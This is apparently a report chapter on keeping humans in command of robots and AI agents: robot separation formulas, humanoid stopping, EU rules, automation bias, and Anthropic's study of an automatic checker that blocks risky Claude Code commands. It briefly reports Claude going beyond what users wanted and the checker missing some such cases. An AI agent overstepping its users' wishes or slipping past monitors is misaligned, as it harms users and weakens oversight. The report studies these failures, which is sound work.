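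Restarting the agent may not help if nobody knows whether it had finished record 6,000. A safer plan is to copy all the records, check the copy, switch staff to the new database, and delete the old records only after some weeks of use. The agent can then stop at any point before the switch without affecting anyone's work. The switch itself should either happen completely or not at all. The agent should ask any questions before the switch, when a person can still say no without repairing anything.

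## Keeping people in command when they work beside robots

A person who works within reach of a robot may have no time to answer a question from it. Suppose a robot arm in the hospital's supply warehouse stacks boxes on trolleys while a packer checks the labels a step away. The packer shares the job with the arm and supervises it, with the power to stop or correct it. The arm could also hurt the packer, so the safeguards have to work even when the packer is looking away. To be in command, the packer also needs authority over the task and some warning of what the arm will do next.

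### The main safeguards

ISO 10218 is the international standard for industrial robots. Its second part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers installing them in a workplace. The current edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. This part of the standard applies to industrial sites where the public has little or no access and everyone near the robot is a working adult, so it suits robots in the warehouse but not the delivery robot on the hospital wards.

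ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely work beside a robot arm depends on what the arm is doing. For example, a small, hot metal bolt is a more harmful load than a large box of paper tissues. The installer therefore has to validate the whole application, including the objects the arm handles and the program it runs.

The 2016 specification, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices*, listed four safeguards: a monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. All four remain in the 2025 edition, though the monitored stop is now a general safety function called "monitored standstill". The arm stays switched on but holds still while the packer is close, so work can resume quickly once the packer steps away. If the arm moves while the packer is close, a separate function triggers a full stop.

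In hand guiding, the packer holds a handle and steers the arm directly, much as they would use a tool. The handle usually has a three-position switch that allows movement only in the middle position, so the arm stops if a frightened person lets go or clenches.

Power and force limiting lets the arm touch the packer but restricts how hard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions and describes limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body. Separate limits apply to a blow, from which a hand can recoil, and a squeeze that traps it against a fixed surface. The tables are formally only guidance, but the installer must measure contact forces and pressures. In practice, the limits favour slow robots. A moving mass m has energy ½mv², so an arm that slows from 1 metre per second to 0.25 strikes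 with a sixteenth of the energy. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that speed and separation monitoring, which aims to stop the arm before it can touch anyone, will often suit faster work better.

### Working out the separation distance

To prevent contact, the arm must start to stop while the packer is still far enough away. The minimum distance is

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Zₕ + Zᵣ

where vₕ and vᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, Tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, and Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the edge of the monitored zone before the sensor responds, and Zₕ and Zᵣ allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

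This is the 2016 formula as given in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026). Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO moved the separation formulas into an annex of the 2025 edition and made them binding.

Suppose a packer walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot arm that moves at 1 metre per second and takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

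| Term | What happens | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) | The person keeps walking until the robot is still | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 |
| vᵣTᵣ | The robot keeps moving until it reacts | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| B | The robot brakes steadily | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C + Zₕ + Zᵣ | Reach and measurement errors | Assumed | 0.15 |
| S | | | 1.04 |

The person's walking accounts for most of the distance. A slower arm can still work much closer to people, because it also stops sooner. At half the speed and half the stopping time, the distance falls to 0.64 metres. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the distance rises to 1.46 metres, so a zone that was large enough at installation becomes too small.

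The allowance of 0.15 metres is also optimistic. *3D detection zone* (2026), from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the October 2025 edition of ISO 13855, a related standard on where to place protective sensors. That edition splits the old allowance C into a reaching distance and a set of supplements for measurement error. If the sensor reliably detects objects 55 millimetres across, a person's forearm can get 388 millimetres into the zone before the sensor responds. If it detects nothing smaller than 70 millimetres, a whole arm can get in, and the reaching distance is 850 millimetres. With DGUV's supplements added, the packer would need a separation of 1.38 metres in the first case and 1.86 metres in the second. At 1.04 metres, the robot's arm could still be moving when the packer's hand reached it.

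The assumed walking speed matters as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* gives a separation of only 0.35 metres, which it describes as conservative. It assumes the person moves at no more than 0.8 metres per second, because the workspace is small. The separation would be 0.53 metres at the 1.6 metres per second that DGUV takes from ISO 13855.

### What separation costs in output

A robot arm that stops whenever someone comes near gets little done, so installers usually add a warning zone outside the stopping zone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the robot's speed falls linearly from normal at the outer edge of the warning zone to zero at the inner edge. If those edges are 2.04 and 1.04 metres from the arm, it runs at half speed when a person is 1.54 metres away. The method also records where people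 stand and walk, and uses this to propose better zones.

The zone can also change size as the robot works. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that surrounds each link of a robot arm with a sphere that grows as the robot speeds up and shrinks as it slows. The system recalculates the size ten times a second. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions.

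The loss can be far greater. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, compared three controllers on a robot arm that repeatedly picked up and placed objects. In simulation, each was tested on the same recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours). The standard controller assumed the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second. It kept the arm exactly on its path but at 15% of normal speed on average, and completed 41 laps. The second controller used the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and the arm would get, and could steer the arm off its path to avoid a collision. With this controller, the arm completed 994 laps.

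However, the second controller often took the arm well away from its path, where it could hit fixed equipment or confuse the operator. Parma and colleagues therefore built a third that could slow the arm as well as steer it, and that kept it within a set distance of the path. Its average deviation was 63% smaller than the second controller's. But the recorded people in the simulation could not react to the robot, which is a weakness that matters for safety. A real packer might jump back from a swerving arm, or step into its new path. The 24-fold difference in output also depends on how often the recorded people came close, and a quieter workplace would lose less output.

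Lost output is partly a safety problem, because people are tempted to defeat a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. When DGUV's researchers simulated an assembly job in virtual reality, cautious participants kept extra distance from the monitored zone, while others took the quickest route and accepted setting off the sensor if it did not slow production much. Floor markings combined with a warning area effectively kept people out, so part of the solution is to show people where the zone begins.

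### Goals, plans and conflicting orders

These safeguards limit how the arm moves but do not determine what it should do. Researchers at LAAS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, worked on that problem with Rackham, a robot that guided visitors round a local museum for hundreds of hours in 2004 and 2005. In *A Decisional Framework for Autonomous Robots Interacting with Humans*, Clodic, Montreuil and colleagues divide the robot's decisions between two main components. An "agenda" creates, suspends and abandons goals. A "supervision kernel" chooses a plan for each goal and is the only component that can send commands to the motors, so two parts of the software cannot send them contradictory commands.

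Before a joint task begins, the robot has to tell people what part they would play and get their agreement on how to do it. If a visitor on a robot-led tour seems to have stopped following, the robot checks whether they still want the tour. When the task ends or the robot has to abandon it, the robot makes sure everyone involved knows.

The agenda can also create goals without a request, such as recharging or looking for someone to guide. That is harmless in a museum, but a warehouse's mandate should list the goals the arm may set for itself. The manager might set the main goal of loading six trolleys by noon. The arm could then propose an order of work for the packer to accept or change. It could skip a crushed box without asking, but it could not choose to put heavy boxes on top of light ones.

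Clodic and colleagues had not yet installed their design on Rackham when they described it, so the robot's hours in the museum are not evidence that the design works. The design sorts people into passers-by, visitors and "troublemakers", who block the robot and refuse to move, and it gives troublemakers no actions at all. That would be dangerous in a workplace such as the warehouse, where the person blocking the robot may be the only one who has noticed that a shelf is about to fall.

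A single kernel also doesn't determine whose order prevails. Suppose the packer tells the arm to wait while a planner in another building tells it to carry on. Hartmann and colleagues report that the remote-control rules in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 give priority to local control. This makes sense because the person on the spot can see more and has more to lose. Anyone nearby should be able to stop the arm, whoever told it to move, since a mistaken stop usually causes only a few minutes' delay. But only someone who can see that the space is clear should restart it, because a person could lose a hand if it starts by mistake.

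### Raising and lowering autonomy

The right division of work can change during a shift. The arm might handle standard boxes alone but need help with a torn one. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviews 42 papers on robots whose level of autonomy changes with context during operation. It distinguishes shared control, where person and machine act at the same time, from traded control, where they take turns, a distinction it traces to Sheridan and Verplank. The packer shares control by guiding the arm round an obstacle while software limits its speed, and trades control by taking over for the torn box and then giving the arm back its task.

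Much of this research concerns who starts a change in a robot's autonomy, why and when. A cautious rule would let the robot lower its own autonomy whenever it detects a problem but let only a person raise it. This rule could strand a rescue robot that loses its radio link, an example from Reinmund and colleagues, because the robot may need more autonomy to continue when nobody can drive it or give permission. As with Devitt's advance directive, the answer is to give permission beforehand, for instance by telling the robot to retrace its route if the link is down for 30 seconds.

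Reinmund and colleagues cite work showing that changing a robot's level of autonomy can improve its performance, but they found almost no qualitative evidence about how people experience robots that do this. This gap is serious because a change the person doesn't notice could be worse than no change. For example, a packer who thinks the arm is waiting for approval may reach across its path just as it starts to move.

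### Predicting what the robot will do

Araiza-Illan and colleagues say responsible robotics requires predictability. They want everyone concerned to have the information they need to anticipate a robot's behaviour, both immediately and in future situations. The packer doesn't have to predict anything for the separation formula to work, but does have to predict what the robot will do to stay in command, because nobody can correct a mistake in time if they learn of it only when it is complete.

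Roboticists call a motion predictable if it is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can work it out early. These two properties can conflict. Suppose a robot arm can put a box on either of two side-by-side trolleys. The predictable path to the left trolley is straight, but for most of the way it looks much like the path to the right one. A path that swings out to the left is longer but lets an observer identify the destination sooner.

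Suppose the movement takes 2 seconds and the packer needs 1 second to recognise a mistake and press stop. The packer has half a second to spare if the destination becomes clear after half a second, but is half a second too late if it becomes clear after 1.5 seconds. A screen that shows "left trolley" before the arm moves gives even more time, provided the packer is looking at it and the arm does what the screen shows.

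A stated goal is more useful if people can rely on the robot to keep to it. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) defines a commitment as one party assuring another that it will act in a certain way, the other expecting it to, and both knowing this. The paper distinguishes the normative expectations that commitments create from mere predictions. If a colleague who agreed to hold your ladder walks off, you can demand an explanation. You may be surprised when a colleague who always takes a break at ten works through it one day, but you have no complaint.

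Fernandez Castro and colleagues turn this into a list of abilities for a guide robot like Rackham. The robot signals what it expects of the visitor and what the visitor can expect of it, such as matching their walking pace. It then monitors whether both sides are meeting these expectations. If the visitor calls "Wait for me!", the robot should recognise that it has broken an expectation, acknowledge this and slow down. In the warehouse, an arm holding a box while the packer cuts the straps should not let go until it has given a clear warning and the packer's hands have moved away.

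They had not implemented the framework when they published it, so it rests on philosophical argument and on lessons from the museum, where the team noticed that visitors lost interest unless the robot kept interacting with them. Making a robot seem committed also carries a risk. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that people tend to treat robots that move by themselves as something like social beings. A packer who hears "I've got it" may put a hand under the box, as they would with a trusted colleague. The arm should therefore give that message only if its brakes can hold the load when the software fails.

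Not every job needs close coordination between a person and a robot. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people who collaborate are committed to the joint activity, respond to each other's intentions and actions, and are ready to help each other. Bratman contrasts this with "prepackaged cooperation", in which people agree on their parts and then carry them out without further interaction. If a packer can check labels in the morning and a robot arm can stack boxes behind a fence in the afternoon, prepackaged cooperation is safer and probably faster. Sharing a workspace is worth the trouble only when the task needs both of them at once.

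### Robots run by general-purpose AI models

A standard based on validating each application is hard to apply to a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language and uses a general-purpose AI model to work out the steps. The installer can test an arm that stacks sealed boxes. But if the packer can also tell it to "tidy the bench", the arm may pick up a knife, and force measurements taken with a cardboard box don't show how it would injure someone with a blade.

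Separation monitoring handles this change better because, like the delivery robot's runtime monitor, it works however the arm chooses its movements, as long as the installer measures the stopping time with the heaviest load. *Learning-augmented robotic automation* takes this approach, with a learning-based robot inside a stop zone calculated with a fixed formula.

Such robots are also harder to predict. The same instruction may produce different movements on another day, so a packer cannot learn the arm's sequence of movements as they could with a fixed program. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an early error can spread through later stages, as the purchasing agent's miscount did. A robot that mistakes a box of glass vials for a box of gloves may break the vials. A deployer can reduce both problems by listing the objects and tools the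 robot may handle, making it display each step before carrying it out, and treating any addition to the list as a new application that needs its own tests.

### Humanoids and the danger of cutting the power

Cutting the power is the final safety measure for most industrial machines, but a humanoid that loses power while walking falls over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap". The safe state for a humanoid is to stand still and keep its balance, which requires power and working sensors and software.

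A team at Siemens put a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, where it moved small cubes between two workstations. A light curtain, which detects anything that crosses its beams, guarded the open side. Certified safety equipment sent a stop signal to the robot over a wireless link. The signal took about 0.1 seconds to reach the robot, which then took another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop moving. This is partly because a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish its step before it can stop, and stopping too abruptly can itself make it fall.

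Ding and colleagues estimate the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, compared with 0.64 metres for the warehouse arm, and the humanoid may also be walking towards them. If the wireless signal takes the full 192 milliseconds that the system allows, the total is nearer 1.3 seconds and the person covers 2 metres. These distances apply only if the robot stays upright. A robot 1.7 metres tall can fall on someone standing 1.7 metres from its feet.

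The team also tested communication failures by cutting the link in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but a robot that fell in 22% of such stops would still have a 5% chance of passing all 12. For comparison, a conventional Siemens emergency stop cuts the power through two monitored switches and is calculated to fail dangerously about 1.45 times in a billion hours. Nobody has a comparable figure for the G1's balancing software, and the robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated.

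Safety concerns about humanoids have arisen outside the laboratory. Yang and colleagues report that a Unitree H1, another humanoid, lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. They also cite a lawsuit in which Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure AI, alleges that the company's humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

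According to Ding and colleagues, no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids existed as of August 2026. ISO has been preparing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. Until that standard is finished, the most defensible arrangement is to keep people out of a humanoid's reach, and far enough away that it can't fall on them, while it is on its feet.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

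In the EU, manufacturers will have legal duties whether or not a suitable standard is ready. The Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive from January 2027. It has specific requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, it must also tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

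Where an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisory function, the regulation also requires that the supervisor be able to remotely stop it, restart it, and move it to a safe position. Outside bodies must assess certain safety systems that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves, so manufacturers cannot certify those themselves.

A manufacturer can define the warehouse arm's task and movement space in a few lines. This is much harder for a humanoid marketed as able to do any job in any room. Its manufacturer will have to restrict what it offers, or define a task narrowly enough to test while still covering enough jobs to sell the robot.

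## Giving the human supervisor a job that can be done

The remote stop that the Machinery Regulation requires is useful only if the supervisor notices in time that a machine needs stopping. Suppose the hospital has a technician watch its delivery robots on a screen and approve the purchasing agent's orders in a second window. Whether the technician prevents any harm depends on how the hospital has designed the job. Two common designs, having the supervisor watch a reliable machine or approve its actions one at a time, work badly.

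### What a supervisor needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and gives four conditions a supervisor must meet to do it. Causal power means being able to change what the system does or what results from it. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or bored person may not manage. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

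An inspector could test each condition with a question.

| Condition | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | What happened the last time the supervisor said no? | The order had already gone to the supplier |
| Epistemic access | Can the supervisor say what the machine will do next and what could go wrong? | The screen shows where a robot is but not that its brakes are worn |
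| Self-control | Could an ordinary person pay attention to this for a whole shift? | One technician watches a quiet screen all night |
| Fitting intentions | What does it cost the supervisor to stop the machine? | A buyer's bonus depends on orders approved per hour |

The first question is about a real event because Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Intentions are the hardest to inspect, since a conflict may be built into the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. Making supervisors account for their decisions can also backfire. If a buyer has to write a report only after overruling the agent, agreeing with it is easiest.

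The four conditions are deliberately vague, and Sterz and colleagues do not say how much of each is enough for a particular use, so an inspector still has to find out whether the supervisor makes a difference. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of oversight, which is based on how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It also divides the supervisor's work into parts that can fail separately. To monitor a machine, a person must have the right information available, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. Identifying which part failed helps in choosing a remedy. For example, a technician who misses a warning in small grey type needs a better screen, but one who sees the warning and misreads it needs training.

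Their other main contribution is to spread oversight over at least three layers. In the real-time layer, the technician stops a robot that is about to hit a trolley. In the systemic layer, an engineer sees from a month of records that the robots brake late on freshly washed floors, and lowers the speed limit. In the compliance layer, an officer checks that the hospital is meeting its legal and contractual duties. This reduces the workload of the technician, who could not have found the wet-floor pattern by watching one robot at a time.

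Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated supervisors would each leave the work to the other. These trials show that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but they do not show that it reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails built in before deployment.

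### Why watching a reliable machine fails

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described most of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on studies of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable, and then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate. That usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

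People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is no easier. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent a year watching may have lost them. Operators also tend to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. And they need to understand what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to work this out. The most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may therefore need the most spending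 on operator training.

Bainbridge adds that monitoring a computer's decisions can be an "impossible task". If an organisation installed the computer because it decides better than a person, the person monitoring it has no sound way to tell which decisions to reject. This is true when checking a decision is as hard as making it. It applies less to the purchasing agent, because a buyer who could not calculate the best stock level can still see that 10,000 boxes of gloves is absurd.

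Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also weakens human supervision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) distinguishes errors of omission, where the person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where the person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. Green cites a study of London police officers using live facial recognition, who judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were.

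The bias is hard to train away because it is partly sensible. If the purchasing agent gets 98% of orders right, a buyer who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time and save time. When such shortcuts have no bad consequences for a while, the result is what Sterz and colleagues call "learned carelessness". According to Green, the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. The EU's AI Act requires that supervisors be enabled to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is unlikely to eliminate it.

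Explanations of the machine's reasoning do not reliably help either. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. People also overrule good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges have often overridden a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and some have done so more readily for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which showing participants a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

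### People against an automatic checker

Most of that research concerns people who receive advice from a machine. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested people who had to approve a machine's actions. Its programming agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before each risky step. Anthropic wanted to replace those requests with "auto mode", in which a separate AI model checks each action and blocks dangerous ones.

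Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The researchers then compared the testers' answers with the checker's verdicts on the same commands.

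Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the rest of this table follows.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the checker's rate stayed level.

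If a person and the checker both had to approve every command, they would have blocked 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), 6 more than the checker alone. The testers caught only 5% of the 116 commands that the checker missed. Had they been equally good at spotting every kind of danger, they would have caught 13.6%, or about 16. This suggests that people and the checker tended to overlook the same commands. If the £3 reviewer in the earlier purchasing example caught 13.6% of errors and each error cost £800, the reviewer would raise the cost of an order from £16 to about £16.80, so the hospital would do better without one.

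Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment. The testers were also not working on their own code, and developers might read a command such as "delete this folder" more carefully when their own files are at risk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but it would have to be enormous to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

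The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment with the same title as Anthropic's article, that the checker is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

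Anthropic also offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if they read each change closely, which few of the testers seem to have done.

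### Plans, interruptions and questions

Users who approve almost every individual permission request can still review plans critically. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

The 3% does not by itself prove that anyone is careless, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The 39% shows that people are making a decision when they review a plan, though not that they are good at finding dangers, since they may reject a plan simply because they want something different. A plan comes once, at the start, and the user can judge whether it is what they want. A request to run one command may be the sixtieth that afternoon, and the user may have forgotten what the command is for.

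People who use the agent a great deal tend to give up approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analysed records of Claude Code sessions. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The figure passed 40% among experienced users, which The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts at about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

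Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but some of the interruptions may occur because people who have turned off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one. Not all interruptions are about safety, either. The Decoder lists the most common reason as supplying missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

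The agent itself supplied much of the oversight. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval before an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment. Counting its questions doesn't show whether it asked at the right times, which is also why a robot's rate of asking for help had to be read alongside its success rate.

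People were less involved in harder tasks. Among companies that build their own products on Claude, people had some part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. A long task has too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

Even people who know the technology well may quickly become more willing to delegate to it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 participants, nearly all of them engineering students, seven short videos each, with an AI system's answers to questions about them. After each video, participants said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it and verify the result, or delegate fully. Verifying was the most popular choice, at 59%. But the odds of choosing more delegation rose by about 22% with each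 task, even after allowing for how much participants said they trusted the system. The study measured only intentions, and more than half of the participants saw the videos in the same order, so the odds may have risen simply because the later videos inspired more confidence.

### How many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor who steps in only when needed can look after several machines. Roboticists estimate how many with a quantity called fan-out:

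F = N/I + 1

where N is the neglect time, for which a robot can work acceptably without attention, and I is the interaction time, which the person spends on it when it needs help. If a delivery robot runs for 9 minutes between problems and each problem takes 1 minute to solve, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. While the technician spends a minute on one robot, the other nine keep working, and each needs help just as the technician becomes free.

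Real robots need help at irregular times. In a standard queueing model with the same averages but random timing, a robot in a fleet of ten waits about 2 minutes for its one minute of help, and two or three robots are out of action at any moment. With five robots, the wait falls to about half a minute, but the technician is idle for more than half the shift. Managers may see that idle time as waste, but it makes a quick response possible. The technician must also work out what has happened to each robot before helping it. If that doubles the interaction time, the fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5.

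The formula does not work when problems have a common cause. If a lift fails and all ten robots request help at once, the last one waits 9 minutes. The average time between problems does not predict this wait because it reflects ordinary days.

Remote assistance for driverless cars has the same weakness on a larger scale. Suppose one assistant serves 40 cars, each car needs help every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. The assistant is busy for only 20 minutes of each hour. If a power cut then puts out the traffic lights and each car needs help every 5 minutes, the assistant receives eight requests a minute but can answer only one.

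Something similar happened to Waymo in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and the company said afterwards that a surge of these requests had created a backlog. In the earlier example, keeping up with the surge would take eight times as many assistants, who would have little to do on any other day. It is more practical to let the car handle the situation itself or wait where it does no harm. A published ratio of cars to assistants is therefore of little use without the number of requests at the worst moment and an account of what the cars do while they wait.

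The same arithmetic applies to software agents. Anthropic found that half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. If reading the result also takes 45 seconds, one person can supervise only two agents. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran for more than 45 minutes. If a person could review that much work in 5 minutes, they could supervise 10 agents, but understanding it may take much longer. Longer runs may therefore only postpone the supervisor's checking.

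### The objection that oversight protects bad systems

Weak supervision could be worse than none if it persuades people to accept a machine they would otherwise have refused. Green makes this argument about governments, based on a survey of 41 policies that take three approaches. Some restrict fully automated decisions, but an agency can get round this by having an official click "approve". Others require that an official have discretion to overrule the machine. The rest call for "meaningful" oversight without defining a standard for it. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies call for, so Green argues that the policies give false comfort, make flawed systems look legitimate, and leave the supervisor to take the blame.

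Green's main example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in the case of Eric Loomis. The court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they exercised their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score if it must not change any sentence, and if it may, everything depends on judges recognising when it is wrong. *Humanwashing* (May 2026) extends the complaint to AI companies' promises of a "human in the loop". It notes that when a regulation exempts systems that involve a person, developers have an incentive to describe their systems that way without saying what the person does.

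One reply is that the evidence is more mixed than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people did catch a machine's errors. Green mentions one of them, in which staff at a Pennsylvania child-welfare agency overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. On this view, when oversight fails, the first step is to find out which of the four conditions was missing and supply it. Green doubts that this can be enough, because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

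That dispute is about facts, and tests of particular supervisors in particular jobs can settle it case by case. Green also argues that even a supervisor who corrected every error would not make it right to use a system whose purpose is unjust. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance itself, and more accurate surveillance might be worse. Redesigning the supervisor's job does not answer this objection. But the objection is to certain uses of machines, and has little force against others, such as an agent that orders gloves.

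Before an agency adopts an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, and it does not mean removing people and letting the machine decide. A hospital should likewise measure how many errors a reviewer catches before counting the reviewer as a safeguard. It would have to repeat the measurement, because a reviewer who is alert during a trial may be approving everything three months later.

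### Comparing the remedies

An organisation that finds its supervisor is missing most errors has several ways to change the job.

| Remedy | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approving plans | The person makes a few decisions that they understand | The machine may depart from the plan |
| Checking samples | Each check gets more time | Most errors take effect before anyone sees them |
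| Planting test errors | Managers learn how much the supervisor catches | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Rotating staff | Attention is fresh | Each newcomer has to learn the situation |
| Automatic checkers | Attention does not fade | They can misjudge what the user has agreed to |

Approving plans suits work with a clear beginning, such as the month's purchasing. The buyer can approve a list of products, quantities and suppliers, and the software around the agent can then refuse any order that is not on the list. Without that check, approving the plan does not protect against an agent that does something else.

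Checking a sample of orders is better for measuring errors than for preventing them. Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders a month, of which 20 are wrong. A buyer who checks each order for 30 seconds spends a little over eight hours a month. In the same time, the buyer could spend ten minutes on each of 50 orders, enough to look up the stock and compare prices. But a random sample of 50 will contain only one wrong order on average, and the other 19 will go through. Managers will learn roughly how often the agent makes mistakes and what kind it makes. This is useful if the hospital can return the goods. They can prevent more harm by also checking the orders most likely to cause it, such as any from a new supplier.

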